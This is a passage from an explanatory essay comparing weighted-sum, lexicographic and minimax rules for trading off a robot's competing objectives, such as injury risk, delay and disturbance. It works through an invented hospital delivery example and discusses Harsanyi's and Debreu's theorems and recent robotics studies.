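# Minimax and lexicographic rules for a robot's competing objectives, and whether some values can be traded at all

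## Why a robot has several objectives, and what it means to sacrifice one

A robot that works among people has to finish its task while avoiding injuring anyone, following the rules of the place, and respecting people's privacy and comfort. Each of these is an *objective*, something engineers want the robot to achieve or avoid. Objectives often conflict, so somebody has to decide in advance how the robot will choose between them. The most common method is to add all the objectives into one weighted score. Two other families of rules don't add them. *Lexicographic* rules put the objectives in strict order, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. *Minimax* rules make the worst-satisfied objective as good as possible. Choosing among these methods involves both mathematics and an old ethical question about whether some values can be traded for others at all.

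### Why one objective is not enough

A delivery robot in a hospital carries medicines or blood samples along corridors that patients and staff are also using. Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, list hospitals among the places where a mobile robot has to consider social norms as well as efficiency.

In *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) simulated such deliveries using 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg. Compared with an all-human roster, adding two robots raised the share of late or incomplete requests by 0.37 percentage points. For every 100 beds, the human porters also lost 11.5 minutes a day of free time in usable stretches of ten minutes or more, and staff spent 56.4 minutes a day helping the robots. Counting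 only the trips that robots completed would miss all of these effects. The model assumes particular staffing and deadlines, so the exact sizes of the effects may not carry over to a real hospital.

A robot also affects the people around it. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?* (Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 40 studies of robots in hospitals from the staff's point of view. Four reported that fitting the robots into daily work disrupted care or made it worse, and three raised the concern that a talking robot might breach confidentiality.

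The robot cannot avoid the conflict by standing still either. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates a hospital floor where stretchers fill the whole width of a corridor. A robot that stops there blocks them, and one that backs away is too slow to stay ahead of them, so it has to turn into a side room and wait. In ordinary crowds, according to *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025), speed and pedestrians' comfort often conflict, and putting safety first often makes a robot overly conservative and inefficient.

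The number of objectives a robot has depends on who defines them. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for service robots that move among people, uses ten numerical measures, four for efficient navigation and six for social behaviour. It describes the choice of measures as an open research question.

*A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, argues for giving artificial agents several objectives (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards). A commenter replied that an agent that computes a list of values and then combines them by a formula has only one objective, the formula itself. That seems right as a point about formulas, but the same commenter saw value in keeping the list because a person can inspect it and can change how its entries are combined while the system is running. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, a computer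 scientist who works on autonomous vehicles, similarly complains in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* that blending everything into a single number makes it hard to see why the robot chose as it did.

### Costs and a common scale

To compare options, engineers turn each objective into a *cost*, a number that is lower when the robot does better on that objective. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues, 2026) defines a cost function as a rule that assigns a non-negative number to each path the robot might take. A robot with three objectives has three cost functions, so each path has a list of three costs, called its *cost vector*.

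The raw numbers come in different units. Delay is in minutes, and disturbance might be a count of patients woken. *Normalisation* puts them on a common scale from 0 to 1:

scaled cost = (raw cost − best value) / (worst value − best value)

Suppose the hospital's quickest possible journey takes 3 minutes and the slowest it would consider takes 23. A journey of 8 minutes then has a scaled delay of (8 − 3) / (23 − 3) = 0.25.

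The formula's result depends heavily on the best and worst values that go into it. Mogami and Tanabe (2026), in *Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest*, point out that in real applications nobody knows the true ones, so software has to estimate them. They also show that rescaling can change which option is chosen, even when the options and the target stay the same. In their example, one objective has a range ten times as wide as the other, and the rule is to pick the option nearest to the target. On the raw numbers, that option is at the far end of the range, with values of 0 and 5 on the two objectives, where lower is better. After normalisation, it is a compromise with values of 0.15 and 3.5 in the original units.

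A scaled injury risk of 0.25 and a scaled delay of 0.25 are not necessarily equally serious, even though each lies a quarter of the way from best to worst on its own scale. Somebody has to choose the end points so that equal scores are about equally serious, or correct for the difference with weights. Smith and colleagues call this the calibration problem. They consider some relative scale between objectives unavoidable, and the problem of setting it unsolved.

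### Four routes through a hospital

Suppose a robot has to bring medicine from the pharmacy to a ward and has four possible routes. The numbers are invented, and the hospital has already scaled them so that 0 is best and 1 is worst.

| Route | Injury risk | Delay | Disturbance to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

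These are scores, not probabilities, so an injury score of 0.30 does not mean that three trips in ten end with somebody hurt. Route A is fast but has the highest injury risk of the four. Route B is the safest but extremely slow. Route C is middling on everything. Route D is fairly safe but slow, and it disturbs patients the most.

An option, such as a route, can be ruled out without deciding which objective matters more if another option *dominates* it, meaning that the other is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. An option that no other option dominates is *Pareto-optimal*, and the cost vectors of all such options make up the *Pareto front*. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) describes Pareto optimality as the condition in which none of the individual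 objectives can improve "without sacrificing performance in another".

Route C would dominate a fifth route with injury risk 0.28, delay 0.30 and disturbance 0.25, because C has less injury risk, less delay and the same disturbance. The robot could discard the fifth route no matter how anyone weighs safety against speed.

None of the original four routes drops out in this way, so all four are Pareto-optimal. From safest to most dangerous, they are B, D, C, A, and from fastest to slowest, the order is reversed. In any pair, the safer route is therefore slower, so neither route can dominate the other, whatever their values in the third column.

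The dominance test uses no weights, and Mogami and Tanabe note that normalisation does not affect it, since it depends only on which of two numbers is larger. Because it uses so little information, it often cannot settle the decision, and here it leaves four routes. To choose one, the robot needs a rule for comparing the objectives, and the rules that engineers and philosophers have proposed do not all lead to the same route.

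### Rules that let one objective make up for another

These rules differ mainly in whether a good result on one objective can make up for a bad result on another. Under a *compensatory* rule, it can. The standard example is the weighted sum, in which the robot multiplies an action's score on each objective (lower is better) by a weight, adds the results, and chooses the action with the smallest total. If injury risk has a weight of 3 and delay a weight of 1, a 0.30 reduction in delay exactly offsets a 0.10 increase in injury risk. Under such a rule, a large enough gain on one objective can make up for any loss on another.

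A *non-compensatory* rule prevents gains on one objective from making up for losses on another, at least in some directions. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot whose operator wants it to keep off people's lawns unless that would send it over a curb it cannot climb. Jia and How write that gains on the lower objective, keeping off the grass, should "never compensate" for a violation of the higher one, avoiding the curb, and a weighted sum cannot guarantee this because its exchange rate is finite. Suppose the penalty is 10 for the curb and 1 for each metre of grass. The robot rightly crosses 5 metres of grass to avoid the curb on a short trip, but on a longer trip with 15 metres of grass, the same weights send it to the curb. A designer who knew the longest possible stretch of grass could choose a weight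 big enough to prevent this, but the stretch varies from one delivery to the next.

A rule can be partly compensatory and partly non-compensatory, allowing trades freely within some limit and forbidding them beyond it.

### Three readings of "sacrifice"

No route in the table is best on every objective. The best scores are 0.10 for injury risk, 0.05 for delay and 0.10 for disturbance. Route A's injury risk is 0.20 above the best, B's delay is 0.85 above the best, and C and D fall short of the best score in every column. People who dislike the weighted sum often say that no objective should be sacrificed for another. When objectives conflict, this is impossible if taken literally, so the demand must mean something weaker. It could mean at least three things.

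**A protected objective is never given up for a lesser one.** The lawn and the curb are an example. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), which deals with AI systems generally, similarly holds that a violation of privacy should not become acceptable because the answer was helpful. Wongpiromsarn takes the same position on safety in robots. On this reading, the higher objective is protected from the lower ones, but they are not protected from it. If injury risk comes first in a strict ranking, a route with costs (0.099, 1.00, 1.00) beats Route B, whose injury risk is 0.10. The robot would accept the worst possible delay and disturbance to reduce injury risk by 0.001. Strict priority can sacrifice every lower objective entirely, which in a hospital may mean that someone's medicine arrives late.

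**The worst-served objective always comes first.** Here no objective has permanent priority. On Route D, the worst-served objective is delay, at 0.50. Moving from D to C reduces the largest cost to 0.25 but raises injury risk from 0.18 to 0.25. Someone who thinks of safety as protected will say the slogan was supposed to forbid this move, while someone who worries about neglected objectives will say it was supposed to forbid staying on D.

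**Every objective must meet a minimum standard.** The robot may trade objectives against each other as long as no cost score exceeds a set limit. A limit of 0.60 on each score would rule out only Route B. This reading allows small sacrifices and forbids large ones, which is perhaps closest to what people ordinarily mean. However, it may be impossible to meet all the limits at once. A limit of 0.20 on each score would rule out all four routes.

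Someone can therefore agree with the slogan without agreeing to any particular rule. I may want a robot to protect my privacy absolutely, or only to take it into account, and the robot would have to be designed differently in each case.

### Two meanings of minimax

The word *minimax* can mislead here, because most readers who know it will have learned it in another context. In decision theory it is usually a rule for choosing under uncertainty. Say the hospital has two lifts. One takes a minute, or ten if it sticks. The other always takes four. Minimax across possible states of the world selects the second lift, because its worst case is four minutes and the first lift's is ten. In game theory an opponent takes the place of bad luck. A chess program built on minimax chooses each move as if the other player will make the most damaging reply.

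Minimax across objectives is a different thing. Nothing needs to be uncertain and nobody needs to be hostile. The three costs of Route C all arrive together on the same trip, and the rule compares routes by the largest of their costs. Written side by side, with *r* for a route:

- across states: choose the *r* that minimises the largest *c*(*r*, *s*) over all states *s*
- across objectives: choose the *r* that minimises the largest *wᵢcᵢ*(*r*) over all objectives *i*

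In the second line, *wᵢ* is a weight that corrects for differences in scale or importance. Roboticists call this version the weighted maximum. Wilde and colleagues explain that it scores a path only by its largest weighted cost, apart from a small extra term that breaks ties.

Keeping the two apart matters for the arguments. A common objection to minimax across states is that it is too gloomy, since it lets a remote possibility dictate the choice. That has no force against minimax across objectives, where the largest cost may be a certainty. In the other direction, the existence of clever opponents is a good reason to use minimax in chess and no reason at all to think that delay deserves the same protection as injury. Minimax across objectives has to stand on a claim about fairness among objectives, and it relies heavily on the common scale. (A designer can combine the two, for instance by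 taking each objective's worst case first and then comparing the objectives.)

### Five positions

These distinctions give five positions on how a robot should choose:

- Every objective can be traded at some rate, so the robot should weight the costs, add them up and take the smallest total.
- Objectives belong in a strict order, and a lower one should count only among options that tie on every higher one.
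- The worst-served objective comes first, so the robot should take the option whose largest cost is smallest.
- Each objective needs a cap, meaning a highest acceptable cost, and the robot may trade freely among the options that stay under all the caps.
- Some objectives cannot be ranked against each other, so a robot's rules should leave those pairs unranked, even if this sometimes leaves two options of which neither is better and which are not equally good either.

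## The view that every objective can be traded at some rate

Anyone who thinks every objective can be traded at some rate can use the weighted sum. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning under uncertainty, describes it as by far the most popular method for problems with several objectives, and Razzaq and colleagues call it the most common one in motion planning. For a hospital route *r*, the formula is:

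total(*r*) = *w*₁ × injury(*r*) + *w*₂ × delay(*r*) + *w*₃ × disturbance(*r*)

Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all three doubles every total and leaves the order of the routes unchanged.

### Weights as exchange rates

The ratio *w*₁/*w*₂ is an exchange rate, the extra delay the robot will accept for one unit less injury risk. On the hospital's scale, a full unit of delay is 20 minutes, so with equal weights the robot will accept 12 seconds of extra delay to reduce the injury score by 0.01. If injury has five times the weight of delay, it will accept a minute for the same reduction.

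With all three weights equal to 1, the totals are 0.45 for Route A, 0.75 for C, 0.98 for D and 1.10 for B, so the robot takes Route A, the fastest and most dangerous. Compared with B, Route A saves 17 minutes and adds 0.20 to the injury score. At 12 seconds per hundredth, the added risk offsets only 4 of those minutes.

Someone who finds a trade between objectives reckless can object to its rate or to having a rate at all. Defenders of the weighted sum accept the first kind of objection but reject the second. They hold that some rate is right for every pair of objectives, although offsetting an injury may take a very large gain in another objective.

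### Why add the costs

One advantage of putting all objectives on a common scale is that it simplifies computation. If each corridor contributes its own injury risk, delay and disturbance, the robot can combine the three into a single number per corridor and run an ordinary shortest-path search. A common scale also suits robot learning, because the standard algorithms maximise a single number.

If every weight is positive, the route the rule chooses is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other route does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Any route that did would have a smaller total, so the robot would have chosen it instead. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses this classical result in its proofs.

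Adding also makes choices consistent. Every route gets one number, so if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. Some plausible alternatives don't guarantee this. Suppose a robot prefers whichever of two routes is better on at least two of three objectives, and it has three routes with costs (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2). The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, so the robot could keep switching routes forever.

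### Harsanyi's theorem

Simplicity and consistency don't single out addition, since other formulas also give each option one number. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that comes much closer to doing so. Its subject was the good of a society and the good of its members. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out its three premises, which concern lotteries, meaning options whose outcome depends on chance:

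1. The overall ranking of lotteries, from better to worse, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Each individual's ranking, by what is better for that individual, obeys them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for every individual, it is at least as good overall. If it is also strictly better for someone, it is strictly better overall.

If a ranking obeys the axioms, we can represent it by giving each outcome a number, its *utility*, so that the value of a lottery is its expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Harsanyi concluded that the overall value of a lottery is then the sum of the individuals' expected utilities, with suitable units for each person.

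The proof starts from the third premise, under which two lotteries that are equally good for every individual are equally good overall. Overall value therefore depends only on the individual values. The first two premises imply that overall and individual values are all probability-weighted averages. A quantity that averages this way and depends only on other quantities that average the same way must be a weighted sum of them, plus a constant. The strict half of the third premise makes the weights positive.

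The individuals in the argument need not be people. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies it to the several objectives of one artificial agent. In the hospital, "better for the individual" becomes "better with respect to injury", and the same goes for delay and disturbance. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a similar theorem for reinforcement learning. It also shows that, except in trivial cases, several non-linear rules for combining objectives cannot be written as a single reward that depends only on the current step. A designer who insists on one ordinary reward function is therefore largely limited to a weighted sum.

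Harsanyi's premises imply that exchange rates exist, but they do not determine the weights that set those rates. Each utility scale has an arbitrary unit, and the sum is correct only if someone chooses the units correctly.

People have also disputed the premises. Continuity, one of the usual expected utility axioms, requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Someone who thinks that no gain in speed could justify any added chance of a death will reject this axiom, so the theorem assumes part of what is in dispute. Greaves reports that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the third premise. The analogous worry for a robot is that an option can have a good average on each objective even though one objective or another does terribly every time. *Consistent Aggregation* points out that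 all the rankings must also use the same probabilities. A single robot with one set of estimates can easily meet this condition, but a group of people who disagree about the facts may not.

Another objection, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that utilities derived from choices among lotteries might not measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" never had a quantitative meaning precise enough to define a separate quantity that Harsanyi missed. For the robot, the problem is more practical. A delay score of 0.50 is twice as bad as 0.25, in the sense the theorem needs, only if a guaranteed 8-minute journey is exactly as good as a coin toss between 3 minutes and 13. They aren't equally good if the medicine is useless after 12 minutes, because the 13-minute journey would deliver it too late.

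AI alignment researchers have used Harsanyi's theorem to justify adding up different people's preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises this use, arguing that even someone who accepts Harsanyi's sum as an ideal may often do better in practice with a different rule. The warning seems fair for robots too, since the theorem describes what a perfectly informed designer would write down.

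### A robot that decides from a table of losses

A recent experiment shows what the view looks like when someone carries it out carefully. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, studied robots that take spoken-style instructions through a language model and must execute each one, ask about it or refuse. An instruction can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. The operator fills in a table of losses for every combination:

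| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are exchange rates, so executing one unsafe instruction counts as much as asking 20 unnecessary questions or refusing five clear requests. The robot estimates the probability of each condition and takes the action with the smallest expected loss.

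Its thresholds follow from the table. Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability *p*, or unsafe. Executing has an expected loss of 20(1 − *p*), and asking has an expected loss of *p* + 2(1 − *p*). Executing is better than asking only if *p* is above 18/19, or about 95%. By the same method, refusing is best when *p* is below 40%, and the robot asks when *p* is between the two thresholds. If the operator raises the loss for unsafe execution from 20 to 100, the threshold for executing rises to 98/99 without any retraining.

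Derner's system estimates the probabilities by classifying the instruction ten times with the language model, asking the model once for graded scores of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk, and combining the answers with a statistical formula. Derner fitted the formula on 432 household instructions and then kept it fixed. The tests used another 441 household instructions, 181 instructions for a factory arm and an indoor delivery robot, and 198 from an existing smart-home benchmark. Derner ran them with three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step.

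The system's average loss on the household test was 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler methods: asking the model directly what to do, giving it the loss table in the prompt, and letting it plan unguarded. Each test compared the system with all three methods in six model configurations, making 18 comparisons. The system did significantly better in all 18 on the household test, in 9 on the two new robots and in 10 on the smart-home benchmark, and never significantly worse. It executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions in any configuration.

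Because of its caution, the robot executed 72% of the clear instructions on the household test, compared with 92% with the direct prompt. The losses in the table determined this trade-off in advance, and an operator who wants less caution can lower the loss for unsafe execution or raise the loss for asking.

These results support the approach, with some qualifications. Derner scored every method by the same losses that the system minimises, which favours the system. Several other methods also executed no unsafe instructions, so the safety record doesn't show that weighing losses prevented them. All the decisions were made on text, with no robot moving, and Derner chose the losses instead of eliciting them from operators. That choice had a limited effect on the results for the new robots, where the average loss stayed between 0.050 and 0.091 as the loss for unsafe execution varied from 5 to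 100.

### Why no weights select Route C

Route C scores 0.25 on all three objectives, and many people would consider it a sensible compromise. A weighted sum can never choose it. Here are the totals under three sets of weights, in the order injury, delay, disturbance:

| Weights | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.98 | A |
| 5, 1, 1 | 1.65 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 | B |
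| 4.3, 1, 0.1 | 1.350 | 1.340 | 1.350 | 1.304 | D |

Trying more weights will not help, and the proof takes only two comparisons. Route C beats A if its total is smaller:

0.25*w*₁ + 0.25*w*₂ + 0.25*w*₃ < 0.30*w*₁ + 0.05*w*₂ + 0.10*w*₃

This simplifies to *w*₁ > 4*w*₂ + 3*w*₃. The weight on injury must be large for C's lower risk to make up for its longer delay and greater disturbance. The same steps for D give *w*₁ < 3.57*w*₂ + 0.71*w*₃ (rounded), because D's lower risk wins if that weight is too large. Weights cannot be negative, so 4*w*₂ + 3*w*₃ is never smaller than 3.57*w*₂ + 0.71*w*₃. No *w*₁ can satisfy both inequalities, so at least one of A and D beats C whatever the weights.

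C is in a dent in the Pareto front. With two objectives, each option is a point on a plot with the ideal at the bottom left. Choosing by a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler from that corner until it touches a point, with the weights setting the ruler's angle. An option behind the line between two others is never the first one the ruler touches. With three objectives the ruler becomes a flat sheet, but the problem is the same. Razzaq and colleagues note that weighted sums find only the options on the outer, convex part of the front.

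*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three decision policies, none of which dominates another. Weighted sums can find only two of them, whereas a rule based on the largest weighted shortfall finds all three. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports the same weakness in a simulated treasure hunt where richer treasures take longer to reach. Learning with weighted sums had difficulty finding the solutions in the concave part of the Pareto front, while a method that kept a set of Pareto-optimal solutions found most of them.

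Missing C is not a mistake if Harsanyi's premises hold and the scores are the utilities his theorem requires. Suppose the robot took Route A on 57 trips in every 100 and D on the other 43. Its average scores would be about 0.248 for injury, 0.244 for delay and 0.186 for disturbance, all better (lower) than C's. The third premise then makes this mixture better than C. By the first premise, a mixture cannot be better than both of the routes it combines, so A or D must be better than C. Anyone who still thinks C is the best route has to reject a premise or deny that the scores are those utilities.

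A hospital reviewing a year of deliveries can reasonably care about averages, but they are less comforting to a patient whose medicine takes 13 minutes by Route D when Route C would have taken 8.

### Exchange rates that nobody meant to set

A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between every pair of objectives, even if its designer never thought about those rates. The best-known examples come from self-driving cars, where researchers train software with a *reward*, a number the software learns to maximize. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2021) develops eight simple checks for reward functions, applies them to published ones, and reports flaws it calls near-universal.

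One check compares a crash with standing still. Another finds the crash risk at which driving and staying put score equally on average. In an invented example, completing a trip earns 1, not moving earns 0 and a crash earns −10. Driving then scores better whenever the chance of a crash is below 1 in 11. Even though the penalty is ten times the reward, a car that crashes on every twelfth trip scores better than one that never moves. For the break-even risk to be one in a million, the penalty would have to be about a million.

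Researchers continued to add driving objectives together into one reward. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) says that driving rewards were still ill-defined and treated safety only as a penalty for collisions, and it proposes a measure of the risk before a collision. A survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), describes rewards that combine collisions, leaving the road, progress and smoothness into a single number, as well as newer rewards that a model learns from benchmark scores. Learned rewards also have exchange rates between objectives, but these are harder to identify.

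A total can also hide a loss. Wu (2026), in *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions*, compared a modified driving planner with the official version on 12,146 recorded scenarios. The benchmark's score is:

collision × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time-to-collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Higher is better for every component. Time-to-collision is the time left before a crash if everyone keeps moving as they are, and its component measures how reliably the car keeps that time within a safe bound. A zero for collisions or for staying on drivable ground makes the whole score zero, whatever the other components are. Inside the brackets, progress and time-to-collision trade one for one.

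Both planners scored 0.937. The modified one made more progress (up 0.00666) and stayed on drivable ground slightly more reliably, but its time-to-collision measure fell by 0.00782, from 0.963 to 0.955, and its collision, direction and comfort scores also fell. Wu proposes accepting a claim of improvement only if the total rises by a meaningful amount and no safety-critical component falls by more than a tolerance fixed in advance. The modified planner fails this test if the tolerance is zero. The changes are small, and Wu doesn't claim that the car would be less safe on a real road, but the example shows that the total can stay the same when a planner shifts from caution to speed.

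*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) is a test suite for factory robot arms with a confidence score out of 100. Grasping success contributes 30 points, avoiding collisions 25, speed 20, performance on unusual cases 15 and comparison with a baseline 10. A single collision removes all 25 collision points, and further collisions don't lower that component any more. A policy that collides can therefore still score up to 75. The conventional scripted controller, which completed all 68 test scenarios, scored 76.

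In Kim's tests, every policy that collided scored 1, far below 75. But a version of NVIDIA's GR00T model that failed all 68 scenarios scored 49, because it was quick and hit nothing. Kim bases approval of robots for work on a check with five requirements, including zero collisions, rather than on this score.

### Correcting the weights

Defenders of the weighted sum can accept these examples and reply that a bad exchange rate is a reason to choose a better one. If ROBOGATE gave 51 points for avoiding collisions and 49 for everything else, no policy that collided could outscore one that didn't. But the GR00T model that never completed a task would then outscore a policy that completed every task with one collision, and someone would have to decide whether that was acceptable. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly sets a collision penalty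 large enough to dominate the other driving objectives. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) instead trains driving policies across a range of weights, with a basic collision penalty that varies from 0 to 3 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

No set of weights makes the robot choose Route C, but changing the scale can. Suppose the hospital squares each score before adding, so that a score of 0.50 counts four times as much as one of 0.25. With weights of 5, 1 and 1, the totals are now 0.46 for A, 0.87 for B, 0.44 for C and 0.50 for D, so the robot takes C, which has the lowest total. Every objective can still be traded, but the rate changes as a score grows. This seems to be the best answer to the proof, though the designer now has to get a curve right for each objective as well as a weight.

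Choosing the rates may take a lot of work. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) report that tuning rewards takes more work as the number of objectives grows, and that combining the objectives into one number hides conflicts between them during training. As they added objectives, standard training tended to produce behaviour that served only one. Their method keeps the objectives separate during training. When a secondary objective, such as saving energy, conflicts with the task, the method removes the conflicting part of that objective's influence. Across 13 standard simulated tasks, it improved performance by 4.6% on average, with larger gains where the objectives conflicted more.

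## The view that objectives should be ranked in strict order

A designer who ranks the objectives does not have to decide how much of one to give up for a gain in another. The best-known ranking of this kind is Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, under which a robot must not harm people, must obey orders unless they conflict with that duty, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) use the laws in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* as an example of a task that is hard to write as one score without sometimes rewarding the robot for putting a lesser objective first.

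### One objective at a time

To compare two routes, the robot finds the highest-ranked objective on which their costs differ, and the route with the lower cost there wins. Costs further down the ranking make no difference. In symbols, with *c*₁ as the most important cost, route *r* beats route *s* if there is some *k* for which

*cₖ*(*r*) < *cₖ*(*s*), and *cⱼ*(*r*) = *cⱼ*(*s*) for every *j* < *k*

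Du, Zhou and Schoellig (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks*, set out the standard algorithm for finding the best option:

1. Find the lowest achievable cost on the top objective.
2. Add that optimum as a constraint, so that only the options that achieve it remain, and find the lowest cost on the next objective among them.
3. Continue down the ranking, adding a constraint each time, until one option is left or the objectives run out.

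Suppose the hospital ranks injury first, delay second and disturbance third. Only Route B achieves the lowest injury score, 0.10, so the algorithm stops after one step, without considering B's 21-minute delay. The robot would still choose B if it took three hours. Only a route that matched B's injury score could beat it by being faster.

If delay comes first, the robot takes Route A. If disturbance comes first, A and B tie at 0.10, and the robot chooses between them using the next objective. No ranking leads to C or D, because neither has the best score on any objective.

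The route chosen by a strict ranking is always Pareto-optimal, because any route that dominated it would have scored better on the first objective where the two differed and been chosen instead. A strict ranking also needs no common scale, since it uses only the order of the routes on each objective. Measuring delay in seconds instead of minutes, or squaring every delay score, doesn't change the order of the routes by delay. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as a given injury risk.

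### Motions that leave the higher task alone

Engineers have used strict rankings since the 1980s to coordinate the joints of a single robot. A robot with more joints than its task requires can use the extra freedom for a lower-ranked task, much as a person can keep a fingertip on a table and still move their elbow.

Take a robot whose arm extends forwards from a base on wheels. The hand's speed is the speed of the base plus the speed at which the arm extends. If the higher task is to hold the hand still and the lower task is to drive forwards, the robot can do both by retracting the arm exactly as fast as the base advances. Engineers call the motions that leave the higher task unaffected its *null space*. If *J* is the matrix that converts joint speeds into hand speed, the null space contains every joint motion that *J* converts to zero. The controller takes the motion that the lower task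 asks for and multiplies it by

*N* = *I* − *J*⁺*J*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any motion unchanged, and *J*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *J*, which gives the smallest joint motion that produces a given hand motion. *J*⁺*J* isolates the part of the proposed motion that would move the hand, and *N* removes it. Suppose the proposed motion for the lower task is to drive the base at 0.2 metres per second with the arm fixed. After the projection, the base drives at 0.1 metres per second, the arm retracts at the same speed, and the hand stays where it is. If the projection removes the whole motion, the robot has to postpone the lower task.

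Du and colleagues trace this method to a 1981 paper by Hanafusa, Yoshikawa and Nakamura, which Siciliano and Slotine extended to any number of tasks in 1991. Projection suits tasks with an exact target, such as a hand position. Many requirements are instead limits, such as not bending a joint past some angle or keeping an elbow at least 20 centimetres from a wall. In 2011 Kanoun, Lamiraux and Wieber handled such limits with a series of *quadratic programs*, problems that involve minimising a squared error under linear constraints. The controller solves one program for each level of the ranking and uses the result to constrain the next program. Escande, Mansard and Wieber published a solver in 2014 that copes better with large problems.

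Du and colleagues' own controller also looks one second ahead. They tested it in 25 trials on a six-jointed arm mounted on a wheeled base. The robot had to hold its hand in place while its base followed targets too far away to reach without moving the hand. The base drove until the arm was fully stretched, then stopped. On average, the controller followed the base's targets 42% better than an older strict-priority method. Part of that gap comes from tuning. The team tuned both methods for the first half of each trial but compared them on the second half, where the older method's settings no longer suited the task.

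In another test, the robot made deliveries to three people over four rounds. It finished 2.3 times faster than a robot that did one task at a time, because the base could start moving towards the next person while the hand was still holding something out to the previous one.

A lower task can therefore achieve a lot without making a higher one do worse, as long as the robot has enough freedom left. But neither comparison shows how ranking safety above convenience would perform, because the ranked tasks were the robot's errands, in the order it had to do them. Collision avoidance was a separate constraint. On the real robot, the team turned it into a penalty added to the other costs, because sensor noise could otherwise leave the controller with no solution.

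### Why no single score can express the ranking

A weighted sum gives each option a single number, but even a very large weight on injury doesn't guarantee the same choices as a strict ranking. Whatever the weight, the two methods can disagree when options have close enough injury scores. With weights of 5, 1 and 1, the weighted sum chose Route B, as the strict ranking does. Suppose the hospital then opens Route E, with an injury score of 0.11, a delay of 0.05 and a disturbance of 0.10. E is 17 minutes faster than B and only slightly riskier. The strict ranking still selects B, but the weighted sum selects E unless the weight on injury is above 85. If E's injury score were 0.101, the weight would have to be above 850.

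More complicated formulas fail too, because no real-valued score can represent a lexicographic order over continuous quantities, as the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954. Suppose such a score existed, with lower scores for better options. For each injury level *x*, take two options, one with no delay and one with a delay of 1. The option without delay is better, so its score is lower, and there is a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different values of *x* cannot overlap, because both options at a lower injury level beat both options at a higher one. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each value of *x* would have a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score exists.

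Razzaq and colleagues prove the same result for the costs of robot motions, and conclude that neither a weighted sum nor a weighted maximum can guarantee the right answer. They also describe an exception, in which every cost is a whole number no larger than *M* and the weights can be powers of *M* + 1. The hospital's scores, in hundredths, are whole numbers from 0 to 100, so the weights would be 10,201 for injury, 101 for delay and 1 for disturbance. One hundredth of injury then outweighs the largest possible difference in delay and disturbance combined. Route B has the lowest total, 111,110, followed by route D with 188,698.

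A ranking can also be expressed as a single number if its top objective is yes-or-no, such as whether an action is permitted. The designer can compress the lower objective into a limited range, so that every forbidden action scores worse than the best permitted one. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) uses such a compressing function to rank permission above an agent's own aims. This method fails when the top objective is a probability of harm, because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

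The ranking is consistent even without a score, so the robot will never cycle between routes. But the ranking violates the continuity axiom in Harsanyi's theorem, so his argument for adding objectives together does not apply to it.

### Lower objectives rarely get a turn

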